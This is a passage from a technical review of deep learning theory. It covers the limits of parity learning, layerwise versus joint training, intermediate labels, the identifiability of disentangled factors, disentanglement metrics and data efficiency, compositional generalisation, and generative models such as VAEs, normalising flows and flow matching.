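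The bound alone does not prove that training must fail. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual random inputs, and that ordinary training might also manage this from a carefully chosen starting point. The formal results that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite assume that the gradients contain small errors. Parities of only a few bits are much easier to learn because there are far fewer candidates. For example, 50 bits have only 19,600 subsets of size three.

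Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also built a version with pictures. Each example contains k small pictures of a line that slopes up or down, and the label is the product of the k slopes, each written as 1 or −1. Networks that also received the slope of each line learned the task quickly. When networks received only the label, they learned the task for k = 1 and k = 2 but made no progress for k = 3, even with eight times as many training steps. In an idealised version of the task, the part of the gradient that depends on the right answer shrinks exponentially with k.

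They thought that the Pentomino networks had failed for the same reason, rather than because of the local minima that Gülçehre and Bengio had proposed. Knowing the kind of shape in a single block doesn't help predict the label, because all kinds are equally common in both classes. But knowing two shapes does help, since the label must be 0 if they differ. Networks later succeeded without hints, which also suggests that the gradient contained a weak signal rather than none.

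### Does a shallow network have to work first?

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies the same problem with fractals. One fractal starts as a single square, and each round replaces every square with four smaller ones near its corners, giving 1,024 squares after five rounds. Points inside these squares are positive examples, and all other points are negative. A network with 11 layers of at most 40 units can separate the two classes without error, because its layers fold the copies on top of one another. For a fixed depth, the required width grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

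Whether training finds the deep solution depends on where the negative examples lie. The *approximation curve* shows, as a function of j, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the first j rounds and labels every point inside the squares left after them as positive. It starts at 50% and reaches 100% at the last round. If the negative examples are spread evenly over the gaps made in the five rounds, each round adds ten percentage points. If they all lie in the gaps made in the last round, the accuracy stays at 50% until the classifier uses all five rounds.

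Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that gradient-based training is likely to fail for a particular fractal when the examples concentrate on the finest details. They conjectured more generally that if no shallow network can even approximate the labels, a deep network cannot learn them with gradient-based training either. If they are right, the most dramatic theorems about depth, such as Telgarsky's, concern functions that a deep network could not learn this way. They add that shallow networks often do fairly well on real data and deeper ones do better, as the conjecture would suggest.

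### When simple correlations reveal the next stage

A weaker condition may be enough. The shallow network need not approximate the final answer, as long as each layer can find something useful for the next. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, turned this idea into an explicit algorithm, similar to the hierarchical spectral method of Tabanelli and colleagues. Let $z_i$ be the current representation of example i and $y_i$ its label, shifted so that the labels average zero. At the start, $z_i$ is the raw input. Then:

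1. Find the direction in which the representation correlates most strongly with the label.
2. Compute the matrix $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i z_i z_i^\top$, which records how the product of each pair of coordinates correlates with the label.
3. Keep the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues in absolute terms, together with the direction from step 1, and discard the rest of the representation.
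4. Pass the coordinates along these directions through a layer of random weights and nonlinear units. The result is the next representation.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for each layer, then fit a linear readout.

The algorithm approximates the early stage of gradient descent when layers are trained one at a time from very small weights. Under this algorithm, depth helps only when each stage produces a signal that simple correlations in the current representation can detect. The signal must be larger than the random fluctuations in C, which shrink as the number of examples grows.

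Parity labels illustrate this rule. If the label is $x_1x_2$, the matrix has large entries for the pair (1, 2), and the algorithm finds both bits. If the label is $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, all the true correlations are zero, so the matrix contains only noise. But if the label is $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$, the first layer can find the two pairs, and the next layer can multiply them to build the last term, as in the functions of Ren, Wang and Lee.

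Dandi and colleagues tested the algorithm on telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images. It had lower error than a linear predictor or fixed random features. It matched or beat gradient descent when there were few examples or few training steps, but gradient descent did better when there were more of both. The first layer of a convolutional version contained colour and edge detectors, and its deeper features responded to more specific patterns. The theory predicted roughly how many images the algorithm needed before each of its main directions became stable.

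These results show that simple correlations with the label are enough to find some useful visual features. The evidence is weaker for ordinary networks, whose layers are all trained together. When Dandi and colleagues instead trained the layers one at a time by gradient descent, each layer in turn became more similar to the one the algorithm had found, but this clear sequence disappeared when they trained all the layers together. The task of telling animals from vehicles is also broad, and colours and edges may already be quite helpful for it.

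### What training the layers together adds

Training all the layers jointly can succeed even when training them one at a time is impossible. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives an example in which the label is a parity, the product of more than two bits, and each unit can compute only polynomials of degree two. If the first layer is trained on its own, its gradient is exactly zero. With another layer on top, the network computes polynomials of higher degree, so the gradient can contain information about the label. In experiments with small networks, joint training reached nearly perfect accuracy. This is a counterexample to the general principle that deep networks work only if shallow ones do.

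Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, identified another advantage of joint training. A lower layer trained alone may learn a slightly wrong feature, because it tries to account for parts of the target that belong to higher layers. For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard Gaussian inputs, and suppose the target is

$$u + 0.1\,u^2, \qquad \text{where } u = x_1^2 + x_2.$$

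The right feature for the first layer is u. But if that layer can compute only quadratic functions and has to fit the target by itself, the best fit is

$$1.6\,x_1^2 + 1.2\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_2^2 - 0.3.$$

This feature has the wrong proportions and an unwanted $x_2^2$ term. Once a second layer learns to supply the $0.1u^2$ part, the first layer only has to fit $u$, and further training can correct the feature.

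Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a version of gradient descent can use this process to learn certain polynomials built from many layers of quadratic functions. The number of examples and the running time grow only as a power of the input dimension. They knew of no layer-by-layer method that does the same. Their proof requires higher levels to contribute much less to the target than lower ones, so the lower layers get a roughly correct signal from the start. This signal can be somewhat contaminated, whereas Ren and colleagues' proof about layer-by-layer training needed a clean one. Neural Low-Degree Filtering does not include such corrections, and Dandi and colleagues list them as future work.

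### Labels for the simpler concepts

If the final label contains too few clues about the intermediate concepts, a teacher can supply more labels. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) analysed data in which each example has many yes-or-no labels. Each of the simplest labels is the sign of a polynomial of limited degree in the input, and each harder label depends in the same way on simpler labels. For a picture, the labels might range from "red pixel" through "curved line" to "leaf". The learner gets all the labels but isn't told which are simple or how they depend on one another.

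Daniely proved that a residual network trained one layer at a time can learn all the labels. If the degree is fixed and the polynomial coefficients are limited, the number of examples and the running time are polynomial in the problem size. The first layer learns the simplest labels, and the residual connections carry its predictions to later layers. Those layers make the predictions more reliable until the next labels become easy to learn.

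Parity becomes learnable if a teacher adds labels for intermediate products. For the product of 30 bits, these could be the product of the first two bits, the first three, and so on, so that each new label is the product of the previous one and one more bit. More generally, such a hierarchy can include any circuit of polynomial size, however deep, even one that computes a cryptographic function.

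The teacher does not need to know every intermediate step. Daniely models a brain as a circuit with d neurons at each level and assumes that each extra label is a majority vote of k randomly chosen neurons from one level. A learnable hierarchy very probably exists if the number of labels per level is somewhat larger than $k^2 d \log|\mathcal{X}|$, where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible inputs. With 1,000 neurons per level, k = 3 and $2^{1000}$ possible inputs, the formula gives about six million labels per level for every example. The theorem also requires every example to have all of its labels, whereas a photograph in a typical data set might have the label "dog" but not "animal".

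### Curricula, teaching and language

A teacher can also help by ordering the tasks. *Curriculum learning* starts with easier examples or tasks and gradually moves to harder ones. Bengio compares it to an optimisation method that first solves a smoothed version of a problem, then gradually removes the smoothing while tracking the solution. In one Pentomino experiment, Gülçehre and Bengio similarly trained the network only on the hints at first, then gradually gave more weight to the final label.

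Bengio's 2012 paper applied the idea to people, proposing that one person is unlikely to discover many high-level abstractions alone but can learn them from others through language. When one person describes a scene that both can see, and the listener's brain tries to predict the words as well as the sights, the words act as labels for concepts the speaker already has. A child who hears the names of objects can later use those concepts to learn about relations between objects. Bengio suggested that culture lets people combine and improve such concepts over generations, which no individual could do alone. Daniely makes a related suggestion about language models: people have filled the internet with descriptions at many levels of difficulty, which may form the kind of hierarchy that makes deep networks learnable.

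The Pentomino task is weaker evidence for this than it seemed at the time, since later networks learned it without hints. Gülçehre and Bengio also noted that people do not seem to need to be taught the shapes, though people already know a lot about shapes in general. The experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and Daniely's theorem are better evidence for the narrower claim that intermediate labels can make a very hard task easy, but neither shows how much of human abstract thought depends on such help.

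When teaching succeeds, it shifts some of the work of learning to the teacher, who has to find the concepts and label examples of them. As with a shared representation, there is less work per task if many tasks can use the same labels.

### The same picture from different parts

A network can also produce the right output without finding sensible intermediate concepts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly picked the pictures they liked best and the program made random variations of the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues trained the others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

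The outputs were nearly identical, but the networks worked differently inside. In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it splits up what should be a single concept, and *entangled*, because it mixes concepts that should be separate. They suggest that large networks may have the same problem, which could make it harder for them to generalise, be creative and keep learning.

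The experiment shows that a correct output does not guarantee a good representation. It is much weaker evidence about networks trained on large data sets. The search method was not the only difference between the evolved and trained networks. The evolved networks developed through a long series of simpler pictures that people had selected, which is a kind of curriculum, while the trained networks saw only the final picture. Nothing in one picture of a skull shows that the mouth can open while the rest stays the same, so nothing pushed gradient descent to give the mouth its own weight. A network trained on many skulls with open and closed mouths would at least have examples of that variation.

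## Recovering the underlying factors, and whether it saves data

Pictures of many skulls would show a network that mouths open and close, but even an unlimited supply might not lead it to give the mouth its own coordinate. Suppose the pictures vary in two independent factors, how far the mouth opens ($z_1$) and how far the head tilts ($z_2$), each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

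$$u = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ depends only on $z_1^2+z_2^2$, which equals $u^2+v^2$, so u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. But opening the mouth by one unit raises u by 0.71 and lowers v by 0.71, so each new coordinate mixes both factors. A decoder that takes u and v and first rotates them back produces the same pictures with the same probabilities, so it is impossible to tell from any number of pictures which pair of coordinates is the right one.

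Factors are *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as reordering. Identifiability is about what a learner could work out from unlimited data, so proving it does not establish how many examples are enough.

### Independent coordinates that mix the factors

Gaussian factors are a special case if the mixing is linear. Two independent uniform factors fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The new coordinates, u and v, are not independent, because v must be zero at the right-hand corner, where u is largest. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this kind of dependence. It can recover independent factors from linear mixtures if at most one factor is Gaussian, according to a review by Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised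 Deep Learning*.

The clue disappears when the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that one can turn any continuous random vector into independent, uniformly distributed coordinates:

$$c_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad c_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1),$$

and so on, each time conditioning on all the earlier variables. The first coordinate depends only on $x_1$. If $x_1$ is the brightness of the top-left pixel, that pixel counts as an independent factor of the picture, which Hyvärinen and colleagues call absurd.

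The resulting coordinates also depend on the order of the variables. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent Gaussian factors, and we observe $x_1 = s_1$ and $x_2 = s_1^2 + s_2$. Both orders give independent, uniform coordinates. Starting with $x_1$ recovers both factors, apart from a change of scale, but starting with $x_2$ gives a first coordinate that mixes them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version for disentangling. Take any two or more independent factors with a joint density. There are infinitely many invertible maps that leave the joint distribution unchanged, although every new coordinate depends on every factor almost everywhere. For uniform factors, the construction has three steps:

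1. Stretch each factor separately so that it has a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. Rotate the result so that every coordinate mixes every factor.
3. Squeeze each coordinate separately so that it is uniform again.

The 45-degree rotation leaves the factor values (0.5, 0.5) unchanged but turns (0.84, 0.5) into (0.76, 0.24), so changing only the first factor changes both of the new coordinates. A method that learns only from unlabelled, independently drawn pictures cannot distinguish the original factors from the rotated ones.

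Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows that a method for disentangling needs *inductive biases*, assumptions that make it prefer some solutions to others, and that these must suit the data. They do not conclude that disentangling is hopeless.

### What remains of the argument for unfolding

The theorems weaken step 5 of Bengio's argument, in which successful training disentangles the factors. Ozair and Bengio's training formula, for example, scores a code by how well it allows reconstruction and how simple its distribution is. A code can score perfectly on both without separating the factors. Their codes consist of bits, but the problem is the same. If a and b are independent fair bits, then so are a and a second bit that is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. To recover b from this new pair, a learner has to compute whether exactly one of the two bits is 1, which no linear readout can do,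 as the start of this report showed.

The part of step 6 about modelling the data still holds. Both codes have a factorised distribution, and the same few numbers describe either one. The rotated Gaussian coordinates are also as flat as the originals.

How the coordinates mix the factors affects how easily concepts can be learned. After a rotation, a weighted sum of the factors is still a weighted sum of the coordinates, so a linear readout still works, although a concept that depends on one factor out of 100 may now need 100 non-zero weights instead of one. If the mixing is nonlinear, a linear readout can fail altogether. Learning concepts from few examples therefore does not require perfect disentangling, but it does require more than a simple distribution.

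### Extra information that restores the factors

Most replies to the impossibility results add information that the theorems exclude. Time is one source. Suppose the skull pictures come from two videos and the mouth moves more in the second, so $z_1$ has variance 1 in the first video and 4 in the second, while $z_2$ has variance 1 in both. The covariance of u and v is half of $\mathrm{Var}(z_2) - \mathrm{Var}(z_1)$, which is zero in the first video but −1.5 in the second. A learner that requires independence within each video can therefore reject the rotated coordinates.

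*Time-contrastive learning*, which Hyvärinen and colleagues review, turns this into a training task. It cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each data point came from. Under suitable assumptions, the features that solve this task recover the factors at least up to a linear map. The factors must be independent, and their distributions must differ enough between segments. An observed *auxiliary variable*, such as a class label, can replace the segment number, in which case the factors must be independent within each class.

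Another source is pairs of pictures that differ in only a few factors. If only the mouth changes, one original coordinate changes but both rotated coordinates change, so a preference for few changes selects the original coordinates. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) learns from such pairs, and a survey, *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), notes that the method needs no labels for what the two pictures share. The work on sparse mechanisms described earlier makes a similar assumption about change over time.

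A learner can also act on the system to separate its factors. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) trains a network on pairs of actions and resulting observations, and links each action to the degrees of freedom it affects. This separates factors only if the available actions affect them differently. For example, if heat and pressure can only be raised together, the network will not learn to tell them apart.

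Many tasks can identify the underlying factors, as many actions can. If each task depends on only a few factors, its readout has fewer non-zero weights when the coordinates match the factors than when they are rotated. A learner can therefore look for the coordinates that make the readouts sparse across all the tasks. Baxter's learner shared a representation across tasks so that it needed fewer examples, whereas here the tasks also help determine which representation is correct.

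*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA with Unconditional Priors* restricts how the factors produce the data instead of requiring an extra variable. One restriction is that small changes in different factors move the observation in perpendicular directions. This is doubtful for photographs, because turning an object and moving the light can change many of the same pixels in similar ways.

### Labels can recover factors up to a linear map

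Ordinary classification may provide enough information to recover the underlying factors. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved this for data in which the factors form a point z on a sphere. Each class c has a direction $v_c$, and its examples cluster around that direction with a density proportional to $e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}$, where κ controls how tight the cluster is. The proof also requires that different values of the factors give different pictures, and that there are enough classes with sufficiently varied directions.

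If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the log-ratio of two class probabilities linear in the factors. A network with representation f(x) and readout weights $w_c$, scaled by a number β, also has a linear formula for this ratio. Training to the lowest possible *cross-entropy*, the usual error measure for classification, makes the two equal:

$$\beta\,(w_c - w_{c'}) \cdot f(x) = \kappa\,(v_c - v_{c'}) \cdot z.$$

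Each pair of classes gives one such equation. With enough independent equations, one can solve for f(x), which must then be a fixed matrix times z. C classes give at most C − 1 independent equations, so a yes-or-no label can determine only one direction.

In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, linear readouts of the learned representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with five factors in much tighter clusters. Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the category in several sets of pictures, then tested whether a linear readout of the learned representation could recover the other factors. On Shapes3D, which shows coloured objects in a simple room, the readout's correlation with the object's true size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a readout from pixels. On dSprites, the correlation for horizontal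 position was also 0.99, but a readout from pixels reached 0.92. They left out factors that wrap around, such as orientation.

The theorem cannot fully explain these results. dSprites has only three shapes, so matching the label probabilities determines at most two directions. Yet a linear readout could recover the size and both position coordinates, so the hidden layer, which had 512 units, evidently kept information that was not needed to predict the labels. For ImageNet photographs, the factors were yes-or-no descriptions added by people, such as whether an object is darker than usual. Linear readouts beat chance for most of them, but some could also be read from pixels or from an untrained network.

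*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) works out how wide the representation must be. Let n′ be the number of independent directions in factor space that affect the label probabilities. If the representation has at least n′ coordinates, then at the optimum the part the readout uses is linear in the factors. The other coordinates can contain anything. With fewer than n′ coordinates, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In simulations with n′ = 8, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at widths of 2, 4 and 6, and the difference vanished at 8.

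They also identified conditions under which one can recover individual factors:

- If the factors are never negative, the representation has exactly as many coordinates as there are factors, and its values must be non-negative with as little total activity as possible, each unit encodes one factor. The proof also requires particular distributions for the factors.
- If only a few factors are active in any one example, a method that looks for sparse explanations can separate them even when there are more factors than coordinates. Different sparse combinations must remain distinguishable after the compression.

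In a simulation of the second case, an unsupervised method reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true factors when one was active at a time, and did noticeably worse when several were active. Zhou and Klindt then studied real systems, whose true factors are unknown. In four vision networks, units that responded to a recognisable concept were more likely to have a close match in another network. The same pattern was weaker in language models and not statistically significant between two macaques.

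Prediction can replace labels in recovering the factors. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that a model which predicts one representation from another recovers the factors up to a linear map and a constant shift, if the prediction errors are Gaussian and the predictions cover the whole space. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) studies language models trained to predict the next word or word fragment. It treats concepts as discrete hidden variables and finds that, under its assumptions about how concepts relate to words, the representations approximate a linear map of the log-probabilities of those concepts.

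Recovering the factors up to a linear map is enough for a linear readout, so these results support learning new concepts from few examples once the representation exists. But the results assume a perfect fit to the whole distribution. A network trained on limited data may be far from that fit, and the proofs do not bound the data needed to get close. The classification results also assume that label probabilities depend on weighted sums of the factors, which rules out labels such as parity.

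### Measuring disentanglement

To test whether disentangling saves data, researchers first need to measure it. Locatello and colleagues compared six measures on artificial pictures whose factors they knew:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | Whether a linear classifier can tell which factor stayed fixed across a set of pictures, given how much each coordinate changed |
| FactorVAE score | The same, using only the coordinate that varied least |
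| Mutual information gap | How much more information the best coordinate has about a factor than the second best |
| SAP score | How much better the best coordinate predicts a factor than the second best |
| DCI disentanglement | How far each coordinate helps to predict only one factor |
| Modularity | How far each coordinate has information about only one factor |

The rotated skull coordinates have a mutual information gap of zero, because u and v are equally informative about the mouth. But a good representation can also score zero. Two coordinates that record only the sine and cosine of an object's orientation are perfectly modular, but neither is more informative than the other. In the experiments, the measures other than modularity tended to agree, strongly on dSprites and two of its three variants and mildly on the other data sets.

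Most of the networks in these experiments are *variational autoencoders* (VAEs), which learn without labels. A VAE encodes each picture x as a small Gaussian cloud q(z | x), reconstructs the picture from a random point in the cloud, and adjusts its weights to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when the reconstruction is accurate. The second measures how far the cloud is from the prior p(z), usually independent standard Gaussians, as in the rotation example. Raising β above 1 limits how much information the code can contain, which is meant to make the network separate the factors. Other versions penalise dependence between the coordinates.

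### Does disentangling reduce the number of labels?

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models: six kinds of VAE, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points, on seven data sets. The data sets were dSprites, three variants of it with added colour, noise or background, and three sets of pictures of three-dimensional objects (Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D). Each model encoded a picture in ten coordinates.

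Disentangling was partly a matter of luck. The kind of VAE explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The kind of VAE and the strength of the penalty together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. The study found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors.

They then trained classifiers to predict each factor from the code, and measured efficiency by dividing the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled models did not reliably score higher. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version with over 14,000 models and eight data sets, concludes more cautiously that disentangling does not necessarily reduce the number of examples needed.

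This ratio can be misleading. A representation that gives 40% accuracy with 100 labels and 50% with 10,000 scores 0.8, while one that gives 60% and 90% scores only 0.67, although it is more accurate with either number of labels. When Locatello and colleagues compared accuracy directly, the more disentangled models tended to be more accurate on the dSprites variants and to some degree on Shapes3D, but not on the other data sets. They could not tell whether this was because the representations arranged the information better or because they contained more of it.

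van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, chose a harder task. Their puzzles resemble a well-known type of IQ test. Eight panels of a three-by-three grid contain pictures, and the solver must pick the ninth from six candidates. In each row, one to three factors stay constant, such as the colour of the object or the floor. The solver has to work out which ones, then apply the pattern to the last row.

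Researchers trained 360 VAEs on modified dSprites and Shapes3D pictures, then trained ten networks to solve puzzles using the codes from each VAE. Up to about 20,000 training steps, networks with more disentangled codes were clearly more accurate. The FactorVAE and BetaVAE scores predicted this early accuracy best, while the mutual information gap and SAP score predicted it rather poorly. A VAE's reconstruction accuracy was a much weaker predictor, which suggests that the arrangement of the information mattered as well as the amount. By 100,000 steps, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy.

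"Few samples" here means 640,000 puzzles (20,000 steps with 32 new puzzles each), compared with 100 labelled pictures in the other study. The saving is relative to other learned codes, not to networks trained from scratch on pixels, although those networks did worse on average even after 3.2 million puzzles. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* repeated the Shapes3D experiment with codes learned from pairs of pictures, and again found a benefit only with few puzzles.

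The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Reading the value of one factor is easy from many kinds of code, while the puzzles require a network to compare several factors across panels. The earlier study measured how much accuracy remains when there are fewer labels, whereas van Steenkiste and colleagues measured how accurate a network is after a given amount of training. They also used the two families of pictures on which the earlier study had also found some relation between disentanglement and accuracy.

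Neither result shows a saving in total data. In the study by Locatello and colleagues, each VAE processed 300,000 batches of 64 pictures, about 19 million pictures counting repeats, before any labels were used. This much training is worthwhile only if unlabelled pictures are easy to get or many tasks can use the same learned representation.

More recent results are similarly mixed. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports that with 100 labels on Shapes3D, its codes keep 89.0% of the accuracy they give with 10,000, a small gain over the best rival's 86.3%. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) found a much larger difference between networks that predict the properties of molecules. A linear readout of one network, PaiNN, explained 29.6% of the variance in a measure of molecular geometry after 50 labelled examples, while a readout of another,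 SchNet, explained only 26.2% after 2,000. That is a fortyfold saving in labels, but the networks also differ in design, so it is not clear how much of the saving comes from how they arrange information.

### New combinations of familiar factors

A disentangled code might also save data by reducing the number of combinations a network needs to see. If it has seen squares on the left and hearts on both sides, it might not need examples of squares on the right. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested this by leaving certain pictures out of the training data and then having VAEs reconstruct them. It measured disentanglement with the D-score, which comes from the same framework as DCI disentanglement.

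On dSprites, the easiest test left out only one of 243 groups of combinations, ellipses of certain sizes and orientations in one corner. A harder test left out every square in the right half, about a sixth of the pictures. The hardest left out everything in the right half. The VAEs passed the easiest test and failed the other two, however disentangled their codes were. The results on Shapes3D were similar. When the models had to produce a square on the right, the more entangled ones tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones tended to draw a different shape that had appeared there in training.

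They then designed a task that requires combining factors. The network receives two pictures and an instruction, and has to change the first picture to match the second in one respect, such as shape. This led to quite disentangled codes, but not to better generalisation:

| Left out of training | D-score | Error on training pictures | Error on left-out pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small group of combinations | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
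| All combinations of two factor values | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| A whole range of one factor | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

The errors are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

In the reconstruction tests, Montero and colleagues also gave a decoder the true factors as inputs, and it still could not draw the missing combinations, so imperfect disentangling does not explain the failures. A learner can use a factorised distribution to calculate how likely a square on the right is, even if it has never seen one, but not to work out what such a picture looks like. To draw one, the decoder itself must treat shape and position separately, and nothing in its training required this.

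This also helps explain why some earlier work reported success. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) suggests that those studies may have left out so few combinations that a network could fill the gaps from similar pictures. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) likewise says that the early support for disentangled VAEs was not robust at harder levels of the test.

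If the decoder or predictor is the obstacle, changing it should help even when the code stays the same. *Independent Density Estimation* (2025) matched descriptions such as "a red ball" to objects whose attributes were already encoded as separate numbers. A method that combines separate estimates generalised better to unseen combinations than a standard network with two fully connected layers. The method works best when each attribute means the same thing whatever the others are. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) focuses on factors that interact, where highly disentangled models can still fail. For example, a quarter turn leaves a square unchanged but turns a heart on its side, so a network that has seen only squares rotate has little evidence of what rotation does to a heart.

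## Generative models trained on pixels and on learned representations

A representation can make the data's distribution easier to model even if it does not separate the factors of variation. The most direct test of this is to fit the same kind of generative model to pixels and to learned features and compare the results.

### Digits and faces in 2012

Bengio and colleagues tested their hypotheses about mixing and unfolding on the Toronto Face Database and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used two kinds of networks, each with one or two layers. In *deep belief networks*, each layer learns a joint distribution over its inputs and its own units. Stacked *contractive autoencoders* learn to reconstruct their inputs from codes, and training penalizes codes that change when the input changes slightly.

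They ran Markov chains in each layer and decoded the results into pictures. On faces, a chain in the autoencoders' second layer moved from women to men through various expressions within 25 samples, while the first layer gave poor pictures. On digits, a first-layer chain got stuck on one digit, while a second-layer chain moved between digits. Second-layer chains also visited more of the labelled face classes in the same number of steps.

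Interpolation gave similar results. Averaging the pixels of a face and its 200th nearest neighbour produced two overlapping mouths, whereas averaging their second-layer codes produced one. The choice of layer made no visible difference for a face and its nearest neighbour. Between digits of different classes, interpolation in the second layer passed almost directly from one plausible digit to the other. Adding random noise to second-layer codes also did less damage than adding it at lower levels, which is expected if plausible pictures fill more of the second-layer space. However, some of this may be due to the decoder. A decoder trained on digits may turn even an unusual code into something like a digit, whereas nothing corrects an average of raw pixels.

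The paper also reports the error of linear classifiers and a score for the generated samples, where higher is better:

| Features | Error, digits | Error, faces | Sample score, digits | Sample score, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 8.34% | 33.48% | – | – |
| One autoencoder layer | 1.97% | 25.44% | 67.7 | 592 |
| Two autoencoder layers | 1.73% | 24.76% | 121.2 | 2,110 |
| One belief-network layer | 1.62% | 26.85% | −243.9 | 604 |
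| Two belief-network layers | 1.33% | 26.54% | 137.9 | 1,909 |

The classifiers received the raw pixels along with the learned features, so their errors show how much the features help beyond the pixels alone. Most of the improvement comes from the first layer. On faces, the autoencoders' second layer lowers the error by 0.7 points, well within the reported uncertainty of about 2.5 points.

The sample scores improve far more with the second layer, but they are unreliable. To calculate them, Bengio and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures, placed a small Gaussian bump on each, and took the log-likelihood of test pictures under the sum of the bumps. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) showed that this method needs an infeasible number of samples to get close to the true value, even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels. The method can also rank models differently from other estimates,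 and a trivial model that returns averages of similar training pictures can score well. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (2013) adds that the estimate tends to be too low when the chain mixes poorly. The rise from 67.7 to 121.2 may therefore partly reflect faster mixing, which was already visible in the chains, rather than a better model of digits.

### Codes made of independent bits

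In 2014, Ozair and Bengio tested their training formula on MNIST with every pixel set to black or white. Their encoder turned each picture into 500 bits, and the prior treated these bits as independent, so it had only 500 probabilities to learn. To generate a digit, they drew each bit according to its own probability and decoded the result, without needing a Markov chain.

One way to measure how well a representation suits a prior that treats its bits as independent is to count the bits needed to store a picture under that prior. The count was 297.6 for the pixels, 56.9 for the codes of a first autoencoder, and 47.6 after a second autoencoder encoded those codes again. The codes were also sparser, with about 17 bits per picture differing from their usual value, compared with 102 pixels.

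These figures leave out the penalty for imperfect reconstruction, which the log-likelihood includes. A model that treats pixels as independent has a log-likelihood of about −206 per picture (297.6 bits converted to natural logarithms). Ozair and Bengio reached −118.1 on test pictures with a single autoencoder and −114.3 with two stacked ones. The first learned code improved the score by about 88 and the second by about 4. The second code's effect was clearer in the generated pictures. The single autoencoder produced incoherent mixtures of strokes, while most of the stacked version's outputs looked like digits. The stacked version reconstructed its inputs less accurately, but its codes fitted the prior better.

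This required raising the weight of the prior slowly, because raising it quickly made the network lose its ability to reconstruct. In the stacked version, the lower autoencoder kept a low weight on the prior throughout, because the upper one could not recover information the lower one had lost.

### Invertible layers and diffusion

*Normalising flows* avoid losing information by using only invertible layers, so they can be trained with the exact change-of-variables formula. A common type of layer splits the coordinates into two halves, a and b, and computes

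$$(a,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(a,\;\; e^{s(a)}\,b + t(a)\big),$$

where s and t are small networks. To undo it, one subtracts t(a) and divides by $e^{s(a)}$, and the logarithm of the determinant is just the sum of the values s(a). If the data lie near the parabola $b = a^2$, a layer with s = 0 and $t(a) = -a^2$ flattens them in one step. The next layer swaps the roles of the halves. Training continues until the codes look like Gaussian noise. This puts unfolding into practice quite literally.

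Diffusion models can learn a similar map without special layers. In a version called *flow matching*, training mixes a picture x with Gaussian noise ε,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict the *velocity* ε − x from $x_t$ and t. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity back to t = 0, typically in about 50 steps. If the predictions are smooth and the steps small enough, this procedure is invertible, so it is a normalising flow between noise and data. The more a representation has already straightened the data, the less work should be left for the diffusion model.

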